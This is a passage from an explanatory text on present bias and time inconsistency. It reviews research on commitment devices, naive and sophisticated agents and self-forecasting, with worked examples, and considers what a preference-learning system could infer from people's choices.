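For example, suppose people have two days to file a form, and 20% file on the first day and the rest on the second. They may be present-biased, with β = 0.5, and filing may take 2 units of effort on 20% of days, 6 on 60% and 20 on the other 20%. The average is 8, which they discount to 4 if they file tomorrow, so they file today only if it takes 2. By their own long-run standards, they should also file today if it takes 6. Alternatively, they may have no present bias, and filing may take 2 units on 20% of days and 10 on the rest.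 The average is then 8.4, so they again file today only if it takes 2, and they are right to wait if it takes 10. A learner that observes only filing dates cannot tell whether these people need help.

### Reversals without inconsistency

Researchers often ask people to choose in advance and then let them choose again later. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, show that a changed choice proves little about time inconsistency if people learn something in between. Their main result concerns single-peaked preferences, where options lie along a scale, such as hours of work, and a person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With such preferences, the choices contradict time consistency only if the later ranking of some pair of options is always the reverse of the earlier one.

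Suppose that on one day in ten a friend is at the gym, which makes exercising worth 20 more than going home. On the other nine days it is worth 1 less. On average exercising is worth 1.1 more, so a person who has to decide in advance will choose to exercise. If the same person can decide again on the day, knowing whether the friend is there, they will go home nine times out of ten, reversing their earlier choice without any time inconsistency.

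Uncertainty can also distort estimates of β. In a supplement, Strack and Taubinsky analyse someone who divides work between now and later, having planned an equal split in advance. When the time comes, the average change in the split depends on log β plus the average of log(expected later cost / cost now). Suppose the cost now is 1, and the person learns just before choosing whether later work will cost 0.2 or 1.8, which are equally likely. The average of the two logarithms is log 0.6, so by this measure a person with no present bias will put off as much work as someone with β = 0.6 who learned nothing. Uncertainty about today's cost has the opposite effect and can hide a real present bias.

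Strack and Taubinsky show that researchers can identify time inconsistency where they can measure how much people would pay for one option over another. In the gym example, a time-consistent person would pay up to 1.1 in advance to exercise rather than go home. On the day, they would pay up to 20 if the friend is there and would need to be paid 1 if not. Weighted by probability, these prices also average 1.1. A present-biased person's prices on the day would average less than their price in advance.

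Researchers also infer hyperbolic discounting from the answers people give on a single day to questions about different delays. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe a person who would give the same answers but never change their mind. This person thinks a promised reward faces a constant risk of disappearing but does not know how large the risk is. The longer the reward survives, the smaller they think the risk is.

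With suitable beliefs, their weights are exactly those of hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. Like the hyperbolic discounter in the first section, they plan to wait for $110 in 31 days rather than take $100 in 30. After 30 days without mishap, they give a reward one day away a weight of 31/32. The $110 is then worth about $106.56 to them, so they still wait, as a resolute person would, but without having to resist temptation.

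### Two savers who cannot be told apart

Naive and sophisticated people can also behave identically even when the learner knows their rewards and discount function. Pollak's result on saving with logarithmic utility, mentioned in the section on the naive model, is an example.

Suppose a person has 120 to spend over three periods, earns no interest, and has β = 0.5 and δ = 1. They spend c in the first period, and in the second they will spend a share m of what is left. From the start, the whole plan is worth

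log c + 0.5 · log(m(120 − c)) + 0.5 · log((1 − m)(120 − c))

= log c + log(120 − c) + 0.5 · log m + 0.5 · log(1 − m)

The terms in m are separate from the terms in c, so the best c is 60 whatever share the person expects to spend in the second period. The naive person expects to spend half of the remainder and the sophisticated person correctly expects to spend two-thirds, but both spend 60 now.

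| | First period | Second period | Third period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive person's original plan | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Naive person's spending | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Sophisticated person's spending | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Resolute person's spending | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The same holds for any number of periods and any discount function, so no amount of such data would distinguish the naive person from the sophisticated one. A resolute person spends differently, but a time-consistent person who cared half as much about each of the second and third periods as about the first would also spend 60, 30 and 30.

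In *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?*, Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper (2024) extend the result to utility of the form c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where a higher θ means a stronger wish to spread spending evenly. Logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1. They prove that when preferences are inconsistent, the sophisticated person saves a larger share of their wealth than the naive person if θ is above 1, and a smaller share if it is below 1, except in the last two periods, when both save the same share.

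The difference between naive and sophisticated spending can be very small. In the three-period example with θ = 2, the naive person spends 41.4% of their wealth in the first period and the sophisticated person 41.1%. With θ = 0.5, the figures are 66.7% and 69.0%. A learner would need to know θ and the discount function accurately to tell the two models apart from such differences.

Groneck and colleagues show that even at θ = 1, the match is no longer exact if income in the last of three periods is uncertain, because the sophisticated person can then influence what share their later self spends. The match is still exact if only income in the middle period is uncertain.

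### Changing the environment

Many of these obstacles arise because the learner sees the person in only one setting. Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider note, for example, that Heidhues and Strack's result applies to a fixed environment with a single deadline. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch on combining data from several environments to narrow down an exponential discounter's rewards.

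Changing a delay is enough to distinguish A from B. Suppose both are naive and new members must wait one extra step before their first visit. Joining and exercising is then worth −1 − 16/3 + 30/4 ≈ 1.2 to A and 19 − 56/3 + 30/4 ≈ 7.8 to B. At α = 1, A joins 76% of the time and B almost always.

Other changes can show which model is right. Suppose exercise has a benefit of 25, k = 1, and there are no random errors. An insurer announces in advance a bonus that arrives with the benefit and has a known value to the person. The gym also sometimes hands out free guest passes at the door without warning. The thresholds in the last section imply that each type needs a bonus above the following amounts.

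| Model | To join | To exercise as a member | To exercise as a guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Sophisticated | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Resolute | 2 | 2 | 7 |

Bonuses between 2 and 7 make naive people join but not exercise. Resolute people exercise for smaller bonuses as members than as guests, since only members have a plan to keep. The learner can detect these patterns without knowing the fee, the effort or the benefit, but it must assume that all three are the same for every offer. If members enjoy the gym more than guests do, sophisticated people could look resolute.

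### Offering commitment

Commitment devices can distinguish between people who otherwise behave identically. Suppose a bank offers the two savers an account that locks away 30 until the third period. The sophisticated saver expects to spend 60, 40 and 20 but would prefer 60, 30 and 30, so they would give up about 3.5 of their 120 for the account. The naive saver already expects to spend 60, 30 and 30, so they would pay nothing for it. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* suggests that a willingness to restrict one's future choices may be better evidence of present bias than exclusion restrictions are.

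Refusing a commitment proves less than accepting one. Suppose a visit to the gym has a later benefit of 30, and the effort each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. A contract that forces the person to go every day gives an average net benefit of 30 − 20 = 10 per day, but makes them go even when the effort exceeds the benefit. Someone who believes their future β will be 0.8 expects to go whenever the effort is below 24, for an average of 10.8 per day, so they refuse the contract even though they know they are present-biased. In this example, only people who believe their β will be below 2/3 accept.

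### Measuring wishes, forecasts and actions separately

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, reduce the problem to three measurements: what people want their later selves to do, what they forecast they will do, and what they do. Suppose that the gym pays p per visit, the benefit is b, and F(x) is the probability that the effort on a given day is below x. With δ = 1, the three attendance rates are then

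- desired: F(b + p)
- forecast: F(β̂(b + p))
- actual: F(β(b + p))

The table uses the same benefit and range of efforts as the commitment example, with no payment and β = 0.5 for everyone except the time-consistent person. Carrera and colleagues don't include resolute people or unplanned visits, but both fit the scheme. An unplanned visit is one the person had no chance to decide on in advance, as with the guest pass.

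| Person | Desired | Forecast | Actual | Actual, if unplanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-consistent | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Naive | 75% | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Partially naive, β̂ = 0.8 | 75% | 60% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Sophisticated | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Resolute | 75% | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |

The naive, partially naive and sophisticated people attend equally often, and only their forecasts distinguish them. The learner also needs to know the desired rate of attendance, because without it the learner could not distinguish a sophisticated person from a time-consistent one who gets less out of exercise. Attendance, forecast and desired rate together do not distinguish a resolute person from a time-consistent one, so the learner must also see how they behave when they have no plan to keep.

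Researchers can record actions and ask for forecasts, but desired attendance is harder to measure. Carrera and colleagues infer it from what people would pay for an incentive. Suppose somebody expects to go 8 times next month without a payment and 10 times if they get $2 per visit. If they are happy with their expected behaviour, the offer should be worth about 9 × $2 = $18 to them. If they would pay $24 for it, they value being made to go more often at $6, or $3 for each of the two additional visits.

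Carrera and colleagues call this excess the behaviour change premium. In their model, the premium per additional visit equals (1 − β̂) times the sum of the benefit and the average payment. If the benefit is worth $9, the payment averages $1 over the range from $0 to $2, and the premium is $3 per additional visit, then (1 − β̂) × 10 = 3, so β̂ is 0.7. A fully naive person's premium is zero, because they see no need to change their behaviour. The calculation assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much they receive, which is reasonable for payments this small.

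## What the demand for commitment devices shows

To measure a behaviour change premium, researchers have to ask each person many questions about forecasts and prices. Most economists have used a simpler test, in which they offer people a commitment device and see who accepts. The device must only restrict choices, with no bonus, tax break or other attraction, so that someone whose preferences don't conflict over time gains nothing from it. In theory, only people who are at least partly sophisticated should accept, because naive people expect to keep to their plans without the device and resolute people do keep to them.

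### Evidence once taken to favour sophistication

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines. A month later they offered 710 of them, chosen at random, an account that restricted access to their savings, and 202 (28.4%) opened one. The paper reports that over twelve months, average balances grew by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group.

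The survey had also asked people to choose between hypothetical payments at different dates. Women whose answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open the account, as we would expect if they knew about their present bias. But Carrera and colleagues point out that this link disappears for women when the questions are about rice or ice cream, and that Ashraf and colleagues found no significant link for men.

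In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) studied data entry workers in India for a year. The experiment had 102 participants, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, and the standard wage was 0.03 rupees for each field entered accurately. Workers could instead choose a contract that paid half this rate if they missed a target and no more than the standard rate if they met it. They chose it 36% of the time, and it raised output as much as an 18% pay rise would have. Workers also put in more effort as payday approached, which suggests that they were present-biased.

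Other researchers have offered commitment devices to people trying to change a habit. *A triple test for behavioral economics models and public health policy* describes how Giné, Karlan and Zinman offered smokers a savings account that would refund their money after six months only if they passed a nicotine test. Only 11% accepted. Schilbach let drinkers in India choose between a guaranteed sum of money and the same sum paid only if they stayed sober. Between 31% and 55% chose the conditional payment.

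The smokers risked their own money and the drinkers risked the experimenter's, which seems to affect take-up a great deal. Carrera and colleagues list 33 studies of free commitment offers, from savings accounts to self-set deadlines. Among contracts with a penalty, average take-up was 22% when people stood to lose their own money and 47% when they stood to lose money from the researchers.

In *Commitment Contracts*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) reviewed the earlier studies and concluded that there was growing evidence that people demand commitment. They also warned that an arrangement's terms don't show whether it is a commitment device, because that depends on why the person entered it. Someone may lock up savings to keep them from a spouse or a neighbour. That conflict is between two people, so a time-consistent person would have the same reason to sign.

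A laboratory study, *Conquering the inner couch potato*, suggests another motive for commitment. Participants often committed themselves in advance to wait or make an effort for a larger reward. A model in which they did so to increase their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they did so because they expected their willpower to fail.

### Why commitment should be rare

Even a fully sophisticated person has good reasons to turn down most commitment devices. *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (Laibson, 2015) models someone who has to do a task once. Each day the person learns how much effort the task would take that day, and every day of delay costs them $5. The effort is valued at $20 on average, roughly an hour's wage, and β is 0.7. The day before the task becomes available, the person can commit to doing it on the first day or leave the date open. Committing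 prevents procrastination, but it also stops them from waiting for an easier day.

In Laibson's main example, the effort is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $40. The table shows the total cost that different people expect in this case and in a second case, where the cost of the effort ranges only from $15 to $25. The totals weight every day equally.

| Choice | Effort of $0 to $40 | Effort of $15 to $25 |
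|---|---|---|
| Commit to the first day | $20.0 | $20.0 |
| Leave open, sophisticated (β̂ = 0.7) | $16.0 | $23.1 |
| Leave open, partially naive (β̂ = 0.85) | $15.2 | $20.7 |
| Leave open, naive (β̂ = 1) | $15.0 | $20.0 |

When effort varies widely, nobody should commit. The sophisticated person's procrastination costs them only about $1 more than perfect timing would, while committing would cost them $4. When effort varies little, the sophisticated person gains $3.1 by committing, but the partially naive person expects to gain only $0.7 and the naive person nothing. Laibson guesses that setting up a contract costs about $5 in time and money, so none of them would sign one in either case.

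This fits what people do outside experiments. In a later lecture, *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) looks for pure commitment devices that behavioural economists did not invent, and finds few. His examples include software that blocks websites, alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand, and deleting a distracting app from a phone. Participants in experiments also rarely pay for commitment, even when many accept it for free.

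People accept many restrictions, such as deadlines, progress reports and attendance rules, as part of a job or a course. But Laibson observes that employers and colleges don't advertise these. He suggests that people choose an organisation because its members have done well in the past, which a naive person can do without wanting to be restricted. A value learner should therefore not treat a student's choice of a strict college as a request for discipline.

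If Laibson is right that commitment is worth so little once flexibility has value, it is odd that a third or a half of the participants in the experiments accept it.

### Gym members who also committed to going less

Carrera and colleagues studied this with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. About two-thirds also made the same choice for targets of 8 and 16 days. The conditional offer could never pay more than the certain one, so a member should choose it only to influence their own behaviour.

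As a check, the researchers also offered members $80 for going to the gym *less* often than the target.

| Target | Chose the contract to go at least this often | Chose the contract to go less often | Share of those in the first column who also chose to go less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 days | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 days | 32% | 27% | 43% |

The first column alone does not show that sophistication is widespread. A contract to go at least 12 times and a contract to go fewer than 12 times can't both be part of the same plan for self-control. People who chose one should therefore have been less likely to choose the other, but they were more likely to.

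Inattention does not seem to explain this. When Carrera and colleagues excluded members who had failed a test of attention or understanding, overall demand for the contracts to go less often fell only from 31% to 30%. Members did not confuse the two kinds of contract either. Those who expected to make more visits thought they were more likely to meet the terms of a contract to go more often and less likely to meet the terms of a contract to go less often.

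Carrera and colleagues think people find commitment contracts hard to value and err in both directions. In a yes-or-no choice, these errors do not cancel out. Suppose 5% of people want a contract and everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. Then 4.5% sign because they want to and 9.5% sign by mistake, so about two-thirds of the 14% who sign do so by mistake.

Errors can also explain why the same people chose both contracts. Suppose half the members value the offers accurately and reject both, while the other half accept or reject each one at random. Each contract then attracts 25% of members, but 50% of those who choose one also choose the other. People who like saying yes, or who assume that whatever researchers offer is worthwhile, would produce a similar pattern.

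### Why awareness lowered take-up

The experiment also tested directly whether awareness increases demand. In its later rounds, Carrera and colleagues showed a random half of members a graph of their past visits and asked them to estimate their weekly average from it. They also told these members that earlier participants had overestimated their future attendance by about one visit a week.

This information made members' forecasts more realistic and raised the behaviour change premium by $1.36 per dollar of incentive, from an average of $0.66 among members who received no information. So it seems to have made people more sophisticated. Yet it lowered take-up of the contracts to go more often by 8 percentage points, from 52% without the information.

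The theory can explain this if the effort of going varies enough from day to day. In the gym example, a visit has a later benefit of 30, and the effort is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. A contract charges a penalty of 5 for staying at home. A naive person expects to lose 0.9 on average by signing, measured by their long-run preferences, compared with 1.1 for a person with β̂ = 0.8 and 2.0 for a person with β̂ = 0.5. The penalty makes all of them a little more likely to go, but the more present bias they expect, the more often they expect to pay it. None of them should sign, and if they sometimes sign by mistake, the most aware person should do so least often.

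Carrera and colleagues also estimated members' present bias without using the contract choices. When offered no payment, members forecast an average of 11.5 visits over four weeks but made 7.2. The researchers used such forecasts, actual attendance, and the prices members put on incentives to estimate an average β of 0.55 and β̂ of 0.84. Members were therefore aware of only 36% of their present bias. Under a different assumption about how effort varies, the estimates were 0.51 and 0.82.

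These numbers barely differed for people who wanted commitment. Members who chose the 12-day contract had an average β of 0.50 and a β̂ of 0.81. Members who overestimated their attendance most were somewhat more likely than others to sign, which is the opposite of the assumption behind the simple test.

Carrera and colleagues gave the 12-day contract to some members at random. Among those who had wanted it, the contract added 3.5 visits over the four weeks, but 35% of them missed the target and lost the $80. The researchers estimate that people who signed were worse off by an average of $7.91 with the 8-day contract, $18.69 with the 12-day contract and $10.51 with the 16-day contract. These estimates measure welfare by members' long-run preferences and depend on the researchers' model of attendance. In 2024, Brodeur reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results, though nobody has yet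 shown that they hold for other gyms or other kinds of contract.

Some other studies do link commitment to self-control problems. In *Put a bet on it*, Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues report an experiment with 1,629 members of a gym in Stockholm. Offering contracts with money at stake raised visits by 21%, and members with less self-control were more likely to accept a contract. In Kaur and colleagues' experiment, workers who showed more time inconsistency were more likely to choose the penalty contract, but only after they had some experience with it. They may have learned what the contract was worth and so made fewer errors in their later choices.

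### People who break the contracts they choose

People can want commitment for the right reason and still choose too much or too little of it. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) offered low-income people in the Philippines an account with regular instalments, letting clients choose their savings plan and the penalty for missing it. On average the offer greatly increased bank savings, but 55% of the clients who opened an account defaulted and paid the penalty. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, they lost one to two days' wages.

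A fully naive person would not have accepted a penalty, and a fully sophisticated person would have chosen a penalty large enough to work. A partially naive person may choose a penalty that is too small.

For example, the gym member with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 values exercising at −1 at the door. If they believe their β will be 0.52, they expect to value it at −16 + 0.52 × 30 = −0.4. A penalty of 0.5 for turning back then looks large enough, and they may not want a larger one in case they fall ill. They join, turn back at the door and pay both the fee and the penalty. Without the offer, they would have expected to turn back, so they would have stayed at home and lost nothing.

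Some of John's clients may have defaulted for ordinary reasons, such as a loss of income. But people who scored higher on a measure of sophisticated present bias were less likely to open the account, and they tended to choose larger penalties and default less. Partial naivety would produce these differences, but bad luck alone would not. The simple test would therefore mislead here, because it treats take-up as a sign of sophistication.

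For a value learner, a default is ambiguous in the same way as a dropped plan. The client may never have cared much about saving, or they may be partially naive, in which case they cared enough about saving to risk their own money but misjudged how large a penalty they needed. In that second case, an assistant that cancelled the savings plan would serve the preference the client had tried to restrain.

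### Patient people with poor foresight

Low demand for commitment is also what one would expect if preference reversals had nothing to do with self-control. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, model people who give every moment equal weight but cannot see clearly how good or bad future events will be. When they imagine an event t steps away, they perceive its true value u plus a random error, and the variance of the error grows in proportion to t. Because they know this impression is unreliable, they move their estimate towards the value that such events usually have. If that usual value is zero, their estimate is on average

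u/(1 + kt)

where k is the variance of the error at one step divided by the variance of the events' true values. This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, although these people do not discount at all. Gabaix and Laibson compare them to a driver who sees a pothole from a distance, thinks it is small and hits it. Nobody would conclude that the driver did not care about damage a few seconds in the future.

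In the gym example with k = 1, such a person's estimate of the whole plan averages +1 at the start, but their estimate of exercising averages −1 at the door. They will therefore tend to join and then go home, as a naive person does. But they would refuse a penalty for turning back, because they expect to judge the visit more accurately at the door than at the start, and commitment would stop them from using what they learn.

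A learner that wrongly modelled this person as naive would still infer roughly the right rewards, since both models explain the same choices with the same numbers. But it might offer the wrong help. A better understanding of the benefits would get this person to exercise, whereas a penalty would work only by making them ignore their own judgement.

If Gabaix and Laibson's model is right, people should seem more patient in areas where they have experience and when they have time to think, and less patient when they are distracted. These predictions could distinguish the model from present bias. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but showed very little discounting in a task with the same timing that resembled foraging.

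Poor foresight cannot fully explain the behaviour of the gym members in Carrera and colleagues' experiment. On average, they valued each additional visit that an incentive would prompt at $1.78, on top of the money they expected to earn. The patient people in Gabaix and Laibson's model would pay nothing extra to change their own future behaviour.

### What a value learner can infer from take-up

Accepting one free offer is weak evidence that a person is sophisticated. It is weak evidence even about their goal, since more than two in five of the members who signed up to go to the gym more would also have signed up to go less. A learner could offer both contracts and ignore anyone who accepted both, but this may not remove enough of the noise. Carrera and colleagues found that members who chose only the contract to go more did not have a higher behaviour change premium than the rest.

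Paying for a commitment device is better evidence that a person wants it than accepting a free one, because people are less likely to pay out of politeness. Choosing it again after experiencing its effects is stronger evidence still. If the person also keeps to its terms, the sophisticated model fits them well. If they keep choosing penalties that fail to change their behaviour, they are probably partially naive, and the learner should trust their stated aim more than their choice of penalty.

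A person who refuses a commitment device may be naive, resolute or time-consistent, may have poor foresight, or may be sophisticated but need flexibility. Their later behavior narrows this down. If they drop the plan, they may be naive or may have had poor foresight, and if they carry it out, they may be resolute or may never have felt a conflict.

Take-up is more useful for judging whole populations, provided that researchers measure how much people value commitment on a continuous scale. Errors in the prices people give can go in either direction and cancel out on average, whereas errors in yes-or-no choices do not. The positive average premium in Carrera and colleagues' experiment therefore counts against a model in which everyone is fully naive, and the gap between β̂ and β counts against one in which everyone is fully sophisticated. Neither figure rules out a minority of resolute people,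 who would value changing their behaviour no more than naive people do.

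## How well people predict their own behaviour

Whether someone accepts a commitment device depends on many things besides their beliefs about their own self-control. Researchers can measure those beliefs more directly by asking people to predict their own behaviour and comparing the predictions with what people then do.

### A measure of awareness

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, first set out the model of partial naivety, in a working paper that became a journal article a year later. The share of their present bias that a partially naive person foresees is

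awareness = (1 − β̂)/(1 − β)

A person's awareness is the present bias they expect to have divided by the present bias they actually have, with bias measured as 1 − β. It is 0 for a fully naive person and 1 for a fully sophisticated one. Someone with β = 0.7 who believes their β will be 0.9 expects a bias of 0.1 but will have a bias of 0.3, so their awareness is one third.

O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that any degree of naivety can make people behave differently from fully sophisticated people. For example, the gym member with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 wrongly expects to exercise if their awareness is below 93%. If the benefit of exercise were 20 instead of 30, they would correctly expect to go home as long as their awareness was above 40%. Researchers can therefore infer little about a person's awareness from a single forecast, so they need forecasts under many different incentives.

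### Forecasting unpleasant work

Over seven weeks, 100 participants in Augenblick and Rabin's (2019) *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. They also predicted what they would choose when the later dates came.

The pay always arrived after the work. When people decide in advance, both the effort and the pay lie in the future, so β discounts both equally and has no effect on the choice. On the day, the effort is immediate and β discounts only the pay, so a present-biased person wants to do less. Participants chose 10–12% fewer tasks for the present than for any future date. Augenblick and Rabin estimate from this that β is 0.83, a 17% discount on the pay. The number of tasks fell by less than 17% because each extra task is more tiresome than the one before,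 so dropping a few makes the last one noticeably less tiresome.

Suppose someone would choose 100 tasks in advance but 89 on the day. They would predict choosing 100 on the day if fully naive and 89 if fully sophisticated. Augenblick and Rabin's estimates imply that participants understood no more than 24% of their present bias, which puts β̂ at 0.96 or higher. At 24% awareness, this person would predict about 97.

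The estimate of people's awareness relies on the assumption that they discount later pay and later effort by the same β. Since people can save and borrow money but not effort, they may treat the two differently. If they do, the 10–12% fall would still show that they prefer to put work off, but the estimate could be too high or too low.

### Whether payment distorts forecasts

Researchers often pay people for accurate forecasts to encourage careful, honest answers. But people can make a forecast about themselves come true. Suppose the gym member has already paid the fee and will later receive a reward worth 3 if their forecast for today turns out to be right. If they have forecast a visit, exercising is worth −16 + 0.5 × (30 + 3) = +0.5 at the door, so they go in. A naive member would forecast a visit because they expect to go anyway, and a sophisticated one would do so to commit themselves.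 Both would then exercise and look like people with no present bias.

Fedyk (2016), in *Asymmetric Naïveté*, limited this problem by paying only $0.10 to $0.40 for each correct prediction and paying half the participants nothing for their predictions. The results were similar with and without payment. Fedyk also reports that the size of the bonus made little difference to people's predictions or choices in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment. The distortion would tend to bring actions closer to forecasts, so it is unlikely to explain the gap that Augenblick and Rabin found.

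### Gym members and payday borrowers

Outside the laboratory, the contracts people choose are indirect evidence of what they expect to do. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's study, gym members who chose an expensive flat fee gave up an average of $600 in savings over their membership. This does not prove that they overestimated their attendance, because a sophisticated person might choose a flat fee to make each visit free at the door. But members with a monthly contract, who paid more for the right to cancel at any time, were 17% more likely to stay enrolled beyond a year than members who committed to a year. That is harder to explain unless they wrongly expected to cancel when they stopped going.

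In *Naivete, projection bias, and habit formation in gym attendance*, Acland and Levy (2013) recruited 120 students and staff at the University of California, Berkeley, who said they had never regularly used a gym. They offered everyone $25 to go once, and offered one group another $100 to go twice a week for the following four weeks. Before and after those four weeks, participants predicted how often they would go in later weeks.

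The earlier predictions were between 2.5 and 5.5 times actual attendance, and the later ones between 2 and 4 times. Participants also put a value on coupons that would pay them $1 to $7 for each visit. Acland and Levy estimate that participants were two-thirds naive about their present bias, based on how far these values exceeded the money participants expected to earn.

Payday loans are small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) found much better forecasts among people who use them. They studied 1,205 borrowers at 41 lending centres in Indiana, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*. The least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, but the other three quarters were right on average. These results differed sharply from what 103 experts on payday lending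 and behavioural economics had expected.

The borrowers also seemed to know they had a self-control problem. Allcott and colleagues found that these borrowers would pay a significant premium for an incentive to avoid borrowing again.

The table compares these estimates with those of Carrera and colleagues from the previous section. The payday figures come from Allcott and colleagues' paper, as quoted by Heidhues and colleagues. Acland and Levy did not estimate β, so the table uses 0.7, the value they take as typical based on other studies.

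| People and setting | β | β̂ | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid transcription work | 0.83 | 0.96 or more | 24% or less |
| New gym users at Berkeley | 0.7 (assumed) | 0.90 | 33% |
| Gym members in the Midwest | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Inexperienced payday borrowers | 0.73 | 0.92 | 30% |
| Experienced payday borrowers | 0.86 | 0.86 | 100% |

Except for the experienced borrowers, people foresaw at most about a third of their present bias. The studies used different methods, so small differences between their percentages mean little, but all the studies are evidence against full sophistication.

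Clear feedback may explain why the experienced borrowers did so much better. A payday loan soon falls due, and a borrower who has to renew it will almost certainly notice. Skipping the gym gives no such clear feedback, since people can always go tomorrow. This would also explain why the Midwestern gym members, who had experience of membership, were hardly more aware than the new gym users at Berkeley. Heidhues and colleagues report that people's forecasts improve quickly for phone use, another frequent activity, citing research by Allcott and other economists.

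People who borrow repeatedly may also have had different needs or beliefs from the start than people who borrow once. Comparing experienced borrowers with inexperienced ones therefore does not show how any one borrower changes with experience.

### Recognising present bias in other people

Fedyk's study shows that people can be naive about themselves even when they know that others procrastinate. In January 2016, 57 students on an accounting course at the University of San Francisco filled in a survey about a project. They had until 2 April to choose a company to analyse and email its financial statements to the instructor. No two students could choose the same company, so they had a reason to be early. Some predicted when they would send the email, some predicted when their classmates would on average, and some predicted both.

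| | Average days before the deadline |
|---|---|
| Students' predictions for themselves | 22 |
| Students' predictions for their classmates | 9 |
| When students sent the email | 7 |

Among the students who made both predictions, 58% expected their classmates to be later than they would be, and 12% expected the opposite. In the end, 26% of students missed the deadline. The survey was anonymous, so Fedyk could compare only averages. The students may also have been late for reasons other than present bias, such as an unexpectedly heavy workload.

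Fedyk's laboratory experiment isolates present bias better because it compares choices about immediate work with choices about later work. Over four weeks, participants chose about 3.3 fewer rounds of a tedious task when they had to do the work at once. They anticipated virtually none of this drop in their own choices, but they expected other people to choose about 1.4 fewer rounds, roughly 40% of the real drop. Heidhues and colleagues cite a later version of the study in which people understood others' present bias almost perfectly.

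Fedyk attributes the difference to overconfidence, since people also tend to think they drive better than others and will have fewer health problems. A value learner could ask a new gym member how often new members usually go, and the answer may predict this member's attendance better than their own forecast. That forecast may be a better guide to how often they would like to go.

### Whether experience corrects people's beliefs

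One objection to the naive model is that people should eventually learn from their broken plans. Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann tested this in *Learning about one's self*. Participants decided how much to work on each of two set dates. In the week before each date, they predicted how much they would do and stated whether they wanted to commit themselves. At first they were present-biased and naive about it, but after the first date they revised their beliefs from their own behaviour as Bayes' rule requires. Giving some participants a different kind of task on the second date did not hinder their learning.

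Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann conclude that a basic inability to draw the right lessons from one's own behaviour does not explain why people stay naive. But their experiment made learning unusually easy. Participants had to state a prediction and soon saw whether it was right, whereas people rarely write down how often they expect to go to the gym.

If people learn this well, it is puzzling that adults who have broken many plans still misjudge themselves in new experiments. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggested one explanation when they introduced partial naivety: a person may learn that they have a general self-control problem yet still underestimate it in each particular case. For example, someone can know that they always overestimate how much they will exercise and still believe that they will go to a new gym as often as they plan to.

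People may also draw the wrong lesson from their mistaken predictions. Heidhues and colleagues point out that Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann found strong evidence that participants learned how unpleasant the task was, but weaker evidence that they learned about their present bias. A participant who did less work than they had predicted may have concluded that the task was worse than they had thought. Their next prediction would then be more accurate, but they would be no more aware of their present bias.

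### Accurate forecasts from people who misjudge themselves

As explained in the section on the naive model, a gym member who misjudges their present bias can come to misjudge the value of exercise as well. Heidhues and colleagues argue that many people who pass tests of sophistication may have made this mistake. They call this apparent sophistication, and they also use their model to show how such a person can mislead a researcher.

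In a simple version of the model, the amount a person borrows each month equals their need that month minus β times the later cost of borrowing. Suppose the need averages 10, the later cost is 10, β is 0.7 and β̂ is 0.9. In an average month, a new borrower expects to borrow 10 − 9 = 1 but borrows 10 − 7 = 3.

This borrower never doubts their β̂, so they conclude that their usual need is greater than they had thought. They then borrow still more, because they judge each month's need partly by that month's circumstances and partly by what they think is usual. If they give the two equal weight, their belief about their usual need eventually settles at 14. In an average month, they then judge their need to be 12, halfway between 10 and 14, and borrow 12 − 7 = 5, the same amount they expect to borrow (14 − 9 = 5).

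| Person, in an average month | Expects to borrow | Borrows |
|---|---|---|
| New borrower, β = 0.7 and β̂ = 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| The same borrower with long experience | 5 | 5 |
| Sophisticated borrower, β = β̂ = 0.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Borrower with no present bias | 0 | 0 |

Experience has made this person's forecasts perfect but their borrowing worse. A researcher who assumes that borrowers know their own needs will conclude from the accurate forecasts that β equals β̂. The borrower in this example would pay 1 per unit to borrow slightly less, from which the researcher will infer that β̂, and therefore β, is 0.9. In fact β is still 0.7, and borrowing slightly less would be worth 5 per unit by the borrower's long-run preferences.

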